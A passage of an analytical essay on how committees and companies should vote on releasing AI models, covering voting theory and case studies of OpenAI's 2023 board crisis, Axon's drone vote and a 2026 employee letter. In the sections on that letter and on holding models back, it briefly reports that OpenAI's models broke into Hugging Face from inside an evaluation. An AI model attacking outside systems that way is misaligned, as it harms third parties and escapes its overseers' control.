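Raising the quota works in this example only because misleading reports persuade fewer members than good ones do. If both kinds of report are equally persuasive, no quota can separate them. In the earlier example from Dietrich and List's model, even a unanimous vote could not raise the probability above 0.85. That is below the required 0.952, so the committee would need more evidence rather than more votes.

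A unanimous vote can even be a bad sign. *When consensus acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. The paper defends the rule for courts that someone may have captured, because a captured court and an honest one are hardest to tell apart when all the judges agree. A company needn't copy this rule, because honest committee members should often agree that an ordinary model is safe. But if managers may have pressured the whole committee, requiring unanimity offers no protection.

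### Giving better judges more weight

Counting every vote equally wastes information if some members are known to be better judges than others. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), also by Nitzan and Paroush, deals with people who share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it. If their votes are independent, the best rule gives each of them the weight

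log(p/(1 − p))

With natural logarithms, the weight is 0.41 for a member who is right 60% of the time, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%. A member who only guesses gets no weight, and a vote from one who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the other side.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example with two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is less often than one of the best members deciding alone. With the best weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. Under those weights, the two best members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they disagree.

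The same rule applies when a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong delay. At even prior odds, the weighted votes for release must then exceed the weighted votes against by log(20), or 3.0. If the two best members favour release and the other three oppose it, the difference is 3.2, so the committee should release the system despite the majority against it.

Somebody has to estimate these competences, but an AI company can check the outcomes of few of its decisions. Shapley and Grofman suggest that members could rate one another if there is no track record. In *Beyond Condorcet*, Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011) propose using voting records. Both methods can overrate members who make the same mistakes, because those members may rate one another highly and their agreement in past votes can look like skill.

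Rough estimates may be good enough, though. In Shapley and Grofman's example, many different sets of weights produce the same decisions, because only the winning combinations of members matter. Wrong estimates may also reduce accuracy only slightly. If the two supposed experts were right only 60% of the time, the weighted rule would be right 67% of the time, compared with 68% for a simple majority. The company would risk losing about one percentage point of accuracy for a possible gain of five.

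Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping members whose errors are closely linked into blocs and weighting each bloc as one voter. Suppose seven employees always vote alike because they rely on the same report, and two outside evaluators judge independently. If the bloc and each evaluator are right 80% of the time, a majority of all nine votes always matches the employees' view, so it is also right 80% of the time. Counting the employees as one voter raises that to 90%.

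### Approval by one reviewer or by all of them

Organisations can also trade one error for the other by changing who must approve a decision. In *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared what they call a polyarchy, where a project goes ahead if either of two reviewers approves it, with a hierarchy, where both must approve it.

If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. The polyarchy then releases 96% of safe systems and 36% of unsafe ones, while the hierarchy releases 64% and 4%. The polyarchy always accepts more bad projects and rejects fewer good ones than the hierarchy.

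The contrast grows with the number of reviewers. The table extends the example to five reviewers and gives the cost of 1,000 decisions if 95% of systems are safe and a wrong release costs 20 times as much as a wrong delay.

| Rule for five reviewers | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | above 99.9% | 67% | 673 |
| Majority decides | 94% | 6% | 113 |
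| Any one can veto | 33% | below 0.1% | 639 |

Majority rule leads to a far smaller loss than either extreme here, but the ranking depends on how common unsafe systems are. If half were unsafe, the loss would be 608 under a simple majority, 339 if any one reviewer could veto a release, and 199 if release required four votes out of five.

In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extend the analysis to committees. They show that when a committee of a given size requires more members to agree before approving a project, it approves fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. They also mention the hours that committees use and the delays in reaching agreement.

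OpenAI's procedure resembles a hierarchy in that the board's committee can stop a release that the company's leadership has approved. But a second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed. In the example with two reviewers, 4% of unsafe systems get through. If the directors always repeated the leadership's mistakes, that figure would be 20%, the same as with one reviewer.

### When any one company can act

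Several companies that can each release a similar system form a polyarchy, whatever rules they use internally. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that this leads to too much action even if everyone wants only the common good, because when each party acts on its own judgment, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winning bidder valued the item most highly, and so is likely to have overestimated its worth.

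Suppose releasing a model would do one unit of net harm, and five companies each estimate the release's value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one unit. Each company has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is 58%, and with ten companies it is 82%. If the five companies voted and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong release would fall to 3%.

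Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages acting alone in such situations. Companies can apply it by majority vote, or one company can apply it on its own by considering why its competitors have held back. Suppose each of the five companies is right 80% of the time, and one company's evidence favours release while the other four have held back similar systems because their evidence was unfavourable. If release was equally likely to be right or wrong before considering this evidence, the pooled evidence makes it 64 times as likely to be wrong as right. The inference would fail if the others had held back only because they ran out of money or had not finished their models.

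Without an agreement between companies, each needs a higher quota than it would as the only developer. Suppose five companies each put an unsafe system to a vote of nine members who are right 70% of the time. If all five use simple majorities, the chance that at least one releases its system is 41%. If they all require seven votes for release, the chance is about 2%. If one then goes back to a simple majority, the chance rises to about 11%.

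The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the principle, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support it. A majority can be too cautious, and some useful things happen because somebody goes ahead without its consent. This is a serious objection to a general rule against acting alone, but a weaker one for a release that nobody can reverse if it goes badly.

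### A lone release and a lone veto

Letting any one person veto a release creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person decides. If a release would do one unit of good and five people judge it with the same errors as before, at least one of them will veto it 58% of the time.

The two powers still differ because a company can reconsider a veto next month with new test results, but it can't recall a model after publishing the files needed to run it. If the five people reviewed the beneficial system every quarter and made new, independent errors each time, it would pass on average at the second or third review. Real reviewers would often repeat their earlier errors, so the wait could be much longer.

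A veto also applies only to the organisation that grants it, so a competitor can still release something similar, whereas one company's release can expose everybody to the danger. Letting one person block a release is therefore generally less dangerous than letting one person approve it, but it can still do a lot of harm if most systems are safe. A veto that expires after a fixed period unless a majority renews it would reduce that harm while leaving time for another test.

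### How a badly chosen quota can distort votes

Very high quotas can also change how people vote. Suppose release requires all nine members of a committee to agree, each member's private evidence is right 70% of the time, and everyone accepts a cost ratio of 20. One member's evidence favours holding the system. If that member cares only about the committee's decision, they might reason as follows:

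1. My vote matters only if the other eight all vote for release. If anybody else votes to hold, we will hold the system whatever I do.
2. I should therefore decide as if all eight had voted for release.
3. If they voted honestly, there are eight pieces of evidence for release and one for holding. From even prior odds, that makes the odds of safety about 377 to 1.
4. Those odds are well above 20, so I should vote for release.

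The member votes against their own evidence to help the group decide correctly. The third step works only if the others vote according to their own evidence. If all nine reasoned this way, they would all vote for release whatever they knew, and nobody could learn anything from their votes.

In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled how such voters would act if each took the others' reasoning into account. When a single dissent can force an option, people whose evidence favours that option still vote against it some of the time. In the committee of nine, a member with evidence for holding would vote for release about 26% of the time. The committee would release 10% of safe systems and 0.14% of unsafe ones, compared with 4% and 0.002% if everyone voted honestly.

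Unanimity would still stop more unsafe systems than the 7–2 rule in this small committee. In larger groups, it can block more safe systems and release more unsafe ones than a simple majority of honest voters would. With 101 such voters, a group requiring unanimity would release only 6% of safe systems and 0.12% of unsafe ones. A simple majority of honest voters would release almost all the safe systems and almost none of the unsafe ones.

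A quota that is too low causes the opposite distortion. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that honest voting isn't always rational under majority rule, even when everyone wants the same thing. If five votes out of nine are enough for release, a vote matters only when the other eight split 4–4. A member whose evidence favours release would then have five pieces of evidence for release and four against, so the odds of safety are only 2.3 to 1. If a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong delay, that member should vote to hold.

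The 7–2 rule avoids both distortions. A member's vote changes the result only when the other eight split 6–2 for release. If the ninth member's evidence also favours release, the odds that release is the better option are 69 to 1, which is high enough to justify it. If that evidence favours holding, the odds are 12.7 to 1, which is too low. Members can therefore vote honestly, as long as they agree on the costs and the prior odds.

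### What people do when their vote might be decisive

Real people do vote against their evidence under unanimity. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They put people in groups of three or six and gave them private information about a state corresponding to guilt or innocence. The groups decided by majority or unanimity, with or without deliberating first.

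Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, groups reached fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that unanimity distorts votes than that it makes the dangerous error more common.

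The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to doubt that voters usually behave this way. They may be unable or unwilling to reason strategically, or they may value honest voting for its own sake. In a large election, a single vote is so unlikely to matter that even a slight preference for honesty would outweigh the strategic motive. This last reason is weaker for a committee, because each vote is more likely to matter. If nine members are each right 70% of the time and vote honestly under simple majority, any given member's vote decides the outcome in 14% of cases.

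Discussion can remove the problem. If all nine members reveal their evidence before voting, nobody has to guess what the others know. Members who also agree on the costs and prior odds should then all vote the same way, so it hardly matters whether the rule requires five votes or nine. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) challenges Feddersen and Pesendorfer's case against unanimity by adding communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial.

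Members who disagree about the costs have a reason to hide what they know. If release requires a unanimous vote, someone keen to release a model may keep quiet about a worrying result, because one cautious colleague could block the release. Feddersen says in *Judging the jury vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people have thought.

### What happens when neither side gets enough votes

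A high quota favors whichever option wins by default. If release needs seven votes out of nine, three members can force a delay. Requiring seven votes for a delay would instead let three members force a release, which would make sense only if wrong delays did more harm than wrong releases. A company should therefore choose the default before it debates the size of the majority.

*Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) discusses a rule that favours neither side because both options need the same large majority. Its drawback is that the vote often produces no verdict. If nine members are each right 70% of the time and either option needs seven votes, the group chooses correctly 46% of the time, chooses wrongly 0.4% of the time, and reaches no verdict 53% of the time.

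If a vote on an AI release produces no verdict, the company could run more tests and vote again, which would be more useful than treating a 6–3 vote as a final decision to hold. However, the system stays unreleased in the meantime, so the rule still favours delay unless the company sets a deadline and says what will happen then.

### Asking for probabilities instead of votes

A yes-or-no vote doesn't show how sure anyone is. Each member could instead state the probability that a system is unsafe, and the company could compare the average with a limit. If a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong delay, release is worthwhile only if the probability is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

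Suppose eight of nine members put the danger at 2% and one puts it at 40%. They would vote 8–1 for release, but their average estimate is 6.2%, which is above the limit. The average reflects how worried the ninth member is, which is useful if that member has noticed something the others missed.

Averaging also gives every member something close to a veto. A member who states 43% or more pushes the average above the limit even if the other eight state zero. Using the median, the middle estimate, would prevent this, but the median in the example is 2%, so the committee would reach the same decision as the majority.

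Averaging has a theoretical basis similar to Condorcet's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average of many estimates of a quantity approaches the true value if the estimates are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct on average. The last condition is questionable, according to the same source. If a test leads everyone to understate a danger, the average will understate it too.

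The right way to combine probabilities also depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, run independent tests, and each conclude that there is a 10% chance of danger. Because each test adds evidence, the combined chance is 1.2%. If they both reached 10% by reading the same report, the chance is still 10%. A company that always averages would get 10% in both cases, ignoring the extra evidence from the second test. If it always multiplied the odds, it would get 1.2% in both cases, counting the shared report twice.

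### Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer

Asking people to predict one another's votes can reveal knowledge that only a minority has. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) tested a method in which people give their own answer and predict the share of others who will give each answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most voters reject it.

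One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes, because they knew it as a large, historic city, and they expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted on average, so the method correctly chose it.

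Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't have worked, because people on both sides were about equally sure. The predictions helped because people who knew the right answer could also anticipate the common mistake.

The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people usually predicted a fairly even split. The method also made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting on the 290 questions for which Prelec and colleagues measured confidence.

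The art questions most resemble a search for rare dangers. Most artworks are cheap, so people hesitate to call an unfamiliar one expensive. When shown a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognised this only 10% of the time. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

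A release vote might work similarly. Suppose about 10% of a company's staff vote to hold a typical safe model and about 40% vote to hold a dangerous one. Staff who know these rates but are unsure whether the current model is safe will predict a hold vote between 10% and 40%. If 40% then vote to hold, holding is surprisingly popular because it got more votes than predicted, even though a majority vote would release the model.

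Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't overcome incomplete or misleading evidence. The method is also less dependable in small groups. In a committee that has just discussed a model at length, members may predict one another's votes so well that no answer is more popular than they expected.

Voters can also cheat by predicting few votes for the option they favour, so that its support looks surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for honest answers and accurate predictions, but the reward might be small compared with what an employee's shares would gain from a launch.

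The method also ignores how much worse one error is than the other. It is meant to find the answer best supported by the evidence, but a system that is probably safe can still be too dangerous to release. If a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong delay, the company should therefore ask whether the chance of danger exceeds 4.8%, rather than whether the system is safe.

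## What do real votes and petitions in AI organisations show?

Real votes and petitions in AI organisations show a lot about how majorities form but very little about how often they are right. Outsiders can follow three episodes in some detail: OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023, a 2022 vote by the ethics board of Axon, the company that makes the Taser, and a letter about the pace of AI development that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. None of these was a vote on releasing an AI model. The Axon vote comes closest, because the board voted on whether the company should try out a product that might save lives or cause deaths.

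### Four directors against a chief executive

OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its public statement was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job.

The statement gives no tally, but we can probably infer the vote from the board's membership. The board had six members, so a majority was four. Altman left the board, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chair. The other four members were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. If neither Altman nor Brockman voted for the removal, the other four must all have done so, and any one of them could have prevented it.

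Those four votes were not independent. In May 2026, Sutskever testified about the preparations in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. According to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, he had collected evidence of Altman's dishonesty for about a year and put it into a 52-page document at the board's request. Sutskever was himself one of the voters, and if his document was unfair to Altman, it probably misled everyone who relied on it.

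Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). A board can't vote on a release it doesn't know about, so the complaint about candour directly affects whether directors can do anything for safety.

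The three outside directors held no equity in OpenAI, according to the company's statement. Sutskever later testified to a stake worth about $7 billion. If he already held much of it in 2023, his vote to remove Altman put his own wealth at risk, and a vote against the voter's interest is usually better evidence than a vote that serves it. He could still have been wrong about Altman, or have had motives other than money.

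### What the staff letter measured

Within days, most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter demanding Altman's return and threatening to resign. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that hundreds threatened to quit. Press reports at the time said that more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, or roughly nine in ten.

The margin formula does not fit these numbers because it assumes independent voters who all answer the same question. The signers were not independent, and many were not answering the question that the board had voted on. If we count 700 signatures as votes for Altman and the other 70 employees as votes against, the margin is 630. Even if each employee were right only 51% of the time, the formula would give absurd odds of about 90 billion to one that the staff were right.

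They also knew little about the board's case. Khaleej Times reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and interim chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Emmett Shear, who replaced her two days later, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. If the people running the company had to ask for the evidence, ordinary employees had presumably not seen it. But employees knew from their daily work how Altman led the company, so they could judge his leadership better than outside directors could.

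Murati's position shows why the two majorities are hard to compare. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, but she wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She seems to have largely shared the directors' view of his candour, but she agreed with the staff that he should be chief executive that week.

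Sutskever signed the staff letter himself, days after voting for Altman's removal. He testified that he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed, and called the move a "Hail Mary". He had also expressed regret for his part in the board's actions. But he was still testifying in 2026 that Altman had shown a consistent pattern of lying, so his signature was not a vote of confidence in Altman's honesty.

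Signing was also easier than refusing. With more than 700 names on the letter, colleagues could easily notice who had not signed. Later signers could see that the letter was likely to succeed, as in the cascade model. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a plan to take in Altman, Brockman and other employees, which made the threat to resign much less risky. Employees also had money at stake, because a sale of staff shares that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion was pending when the board acted. Nobody has shown how many would have signed in a secret ballot, or without the share sale. At least four of the safety-minded employees who left in 2024 appear not to have signed despite these pressures.

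The letter was, though, strong evidence of what staff would do, and it showed the directors that the company might soon have almost no employees. It also changed which option was better. Once hundreds of people had threatened to leave, keeping Altman out could have wrecked OpenAI even if Sutskever's document was entirely accurate. Jury theorems require a right answer that doesn't depend on how people vote, but here the signatures helped to determine the consequences.

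### Was the board right?

Altman was back within five days. Testimony at the 2026 trial has made the directors' complaint more credible. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that board members and executives described Altman's resistance to the board's oversight. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When Musk's lawyer asked Altman about the accusations of dishonesty, he mostly said he was not aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony.

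A jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to remove Altman.

A director could have been right about Altman's candour and still wrong to vote for his removal. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people might have built the same systems under an owner with no comparable board. Sutskever conceded that the process "seemed rushed", and a better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in 2026 shows that Altman's return was good for shareholders, but it isn't evidence about safety, which was the board's responsibility.

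### The Axon board's vote on Taser drones

Axon's AI Ethics Board worked under much better conditions. Its twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists, former police officers and Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI. Nine of them later described the vote in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023).

In 2021 Axon told the board it was planning a drone-mounted Taser for police. A Taser works only up to about 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun. A drone could bring the Taser close without endangering an officer. The board studied the idea for more than a year and considered only this use.

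The members first designed a pilot programme with the strictest safeguards they could think of. For example, officers could not fire until a supervisor had confirmed that the law and the agency's policy allowed it. The members then voted on whether Axon should run the pilot, assuming it adopted every safeguard. This careful wording meant that nobody had to vote "yes, but only if", as some members of the Vioxx committee did.

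They also looked for evidence on whether Tasers make police use force more often. Axon paid for a review of the research, and the reviewer found only three studies that could help establish cause and effect. In Chicago, the use of force rose by 10% after officers got Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns. In Britain, officers used force 23% more often on shifts that included someone with a Taser, but the researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more severe force, but this was a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

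After a long discussion, the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. All twelve members agreed that the drone might save lives. The four who supported the pilot pointed to the more than 1,000 people whom American police shoot dead each year, and thought the safeguards were strong enough for a trial in a few cities. The eight who opposed it doubted that the safeguards would work in practice. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and many enforce their own rules poorly. Officers fired by one agency often find work at another.

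If the twelve had been independent and each right 70% of the time, a margin of four would make the majority right with probability 0.967. That figure is too high, because they had read the same research, heard from the same Axon staff and argued with one another for a year. They may also have differed over how much risk was acceptable, not just over the facts. It is unclear whether they voted secretly or in turn, but a third of them still voted with the minority after a year together, which suggests that dissenting was not very difficult.

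### Axon's announcement and the resignations

Less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones anyway. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and the drones' new purpose was to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The board had never evaluated that use. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the board's chair, said he had begged Rick Smith, the chief executive, not to go public before consulting the board.

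Axon and the board members who resigned agree on the basic facts. In its press release of 2 June, Axon (2022) acknowledged that a majority had voted against proceeding, but did not give the numbers. It said it had asked the board to reconsider the matter in light of the shootings. The members' account, Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), gives the 8–4 count and names the nine who resigned four days after the press release. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives the board's size as 13, but the members' report gives it as 12, which matches the 8–4 vote.

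Only eight people had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for it. The resignations were therefore a protest against the company for breaking its promise to consult its board, rather than a second vote on the drone.

Axon paused the project on the day of the resignations. Smith said the public discussion had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues, and he regretted that members had left before it could address their technical questions (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The public walkout and the criticism around it stopped the work within four days of the announcement, which an advisory majority of two-thirds had not prevented.

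The members lost their influence over Axon when they left. They had earlier persuaded the company to keep facial recognition off its body cameras. Axon then set up a new advisory council led by one of its own executives, and The Markup found that public reports from the new body were not available on its website.

Nobody knows whether the eight or the four were right. By September 2023 Axon had shipped no Taser drones, though it was still exploring the idea and had bought a company that makes drones for police and military use. Axon estimated that a drone could have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it didn't share the analysis with The Markup. Even a successful pilot might not have settled the dispute, because the board had designed it for an ideal police agency and the majority worried mainly about other agencies.

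### What the July 2026 letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signers wrote that companies may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone.

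The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some readers missed this, including Gold in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. This greatly changes what a signature means, because a person can want the ability to slow down without wanting to use it.

The letter appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and employees had passed it around beforehand (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). It had 1,134 signatures on the first evening (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 by the next day.

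### Why 1,224 signatures are not 1,224 votes

A vote has a "no" column. The letter, like any petition, had none, so nobody can tell how many employees opposed it.

The number of people who could have signed is also uncertain. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's employees who signed, which Trask calculated by dividing the number of signatories by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

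| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

LinkedIn is a rough guide to where people work. Jasmine Wang mentioned 1,386 signatures, probably on this same letter, and guessed that they represented 8–10% of staff. Using Trask's totals, they would be about 5%.

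Even a better count of employees would not show how many agreed with the letter. The share who signed is the share who agreed multiplied by the chance that someone who agreed also saw the letter and signed it. A result of 4.2% would follow if 40% of staff agreed and about one in ten of those signed, or if only 5% agreed and five in six of those signed. The gap between Anthropic and Google could reflect a difference in opinion or in how hard the organisers worked at each company.

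Senior signatories make the count even harder to interpret. The published list starts with chief scientists and founders, and includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. An Anthropic employee who signed was therefore agreeing with the boss, which probably took less of the courage that usually makes a signature impressive. Most people had signed by the first evening, so the published list can't have persuaded many of them to sign, but they may well have heard beforehand who was on it.

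The signers didn't all want the same thing, either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new rules will not sprawl. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote on the letter's website that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Sawyer and Gao might well vote differently on whether to slow down today.

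thezvi praises the wording for getting as much as possible into a text that so many people would still sign. That was good organising, but it means that the total partly measures how modest the request was.

### What colleagues learned from it

The letter still showed that at least 1,224 employees were willing to support the request under their own affiliation, whatever everyone else thought. An outsider who believed that only a handful of people in the industry worried about its speed would have had to change their mind.

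John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing, which was to create common knowledge. Ten researchers may each be worried but think the other nine are not. They all then keep quiet in meetings, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. A public list corrects the mistake because each researcher learns what the others think and that the others now know it too.

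This could affect a later vote. Suppose an employee would speak against a release only if at least 5% of colleagues had openly shared the concern. By Trask's figures, that employee would now speak up at Anthropic but not at OpenAI or Google. A committee at Anthropic would then hear an argument it would otherwise have missed, even though nobody's view of the model had changed.

Events in September suggest that many people had been holding back their worries, and that the letter had not changed this. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat that it was "what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Other researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then voiced their own fears publicly. One resignation should not have surprised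 anyone if the letter's 546 Anthropic signatures had already made such worries common knowledge. The letter may have failed to do this because its mild wording let people sign without revealing how frightened they were.

### Hold the model back, or stop training?

By autumn, the staff who wanted more caution disagreed about what form it should take. Six people told the New York Times that some employees were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Axios reported in November that staff at the two companies considered some models too dangerous to release, and that some insiders wanted new training to stop.

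Holding a model back keeps it away from criminals, but the company still has it and can use it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". In the Hugging Face break-in, one of the models involved had not been released and the attack came from inside an OpenAI evaluation, so voting to hold that model would not have prevented it. If a ballot offered only "release" and "hold", someone who wanted training to stop would have to vote with colleagues who were happy to keep using the model in-house.

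These reports can't show how many people held each view. Axios had more than two dozen sources, and OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn, so the sources were perhaps one employee in 600. People who talk to reporters are also more worried or angrier than average, while a ballot would count contented employees too. Anonymity protected the sources much as a secret ballot would, which probably mattered more after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

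Money was at stake here too. Both companies were planning to sell shares to the public when the New York Times spoke to their staff. Anthropic had gone public by November, and its shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the day of the Axios report. The report may not have caused the fall, but employees who own shares could see that a public argument about safety might cost them money.

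### Agreement was greatest where people had seen least

About 90% of OpenAI's staff supported Altman's return after reading a short public explanation of his removal, while Axon's board split two to one after more than a year of study. If agreement came mainly from knowledge, we would expect Axon's board to have agreed more than OpenAI's staff. The results fit better with differences in how visible people's choices were and what they stood to lose, but the two questions were so unlike each other that the comparison is only suggestive.

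Axon's board is also the only one of these groups whose members published their reasons on both sides, so its vote is the most useful to outsiders. A reader who trusts police agencies more than the majority did can take that into account when deciding how much weight to give the vote. Readers can't do this with a petition signature or with the one sentence OpenAI's directors gave to explain their decision.

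None of these episodes lets us estimate the voters' competence. OpenAI's directors and its staff reached opposite conclusions within a week, so if they were answering the same question, one majority was wrong, and people still dispute which. The Axon pilot never took place. The July signers asked for tools that governments would need years to build and might never use. Even if we learned that the directors, the Axon majority and the July signers had all been right, that would be weak evidence of competence, because three coin tosses would match that record one time in eight.

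The sample is also skewed towards cases that attracted publicity. We know about OpenAI's vote because it failed and ended up in court, about Axon's because the company ignored it and nine members resigned, and about the letter because its organisers wanted attention. If a safety committee quietly voted to delay a model and was right, outsiders wouldn't know. OpenAI's own committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so we can't tell whether, or how often, it has done this.
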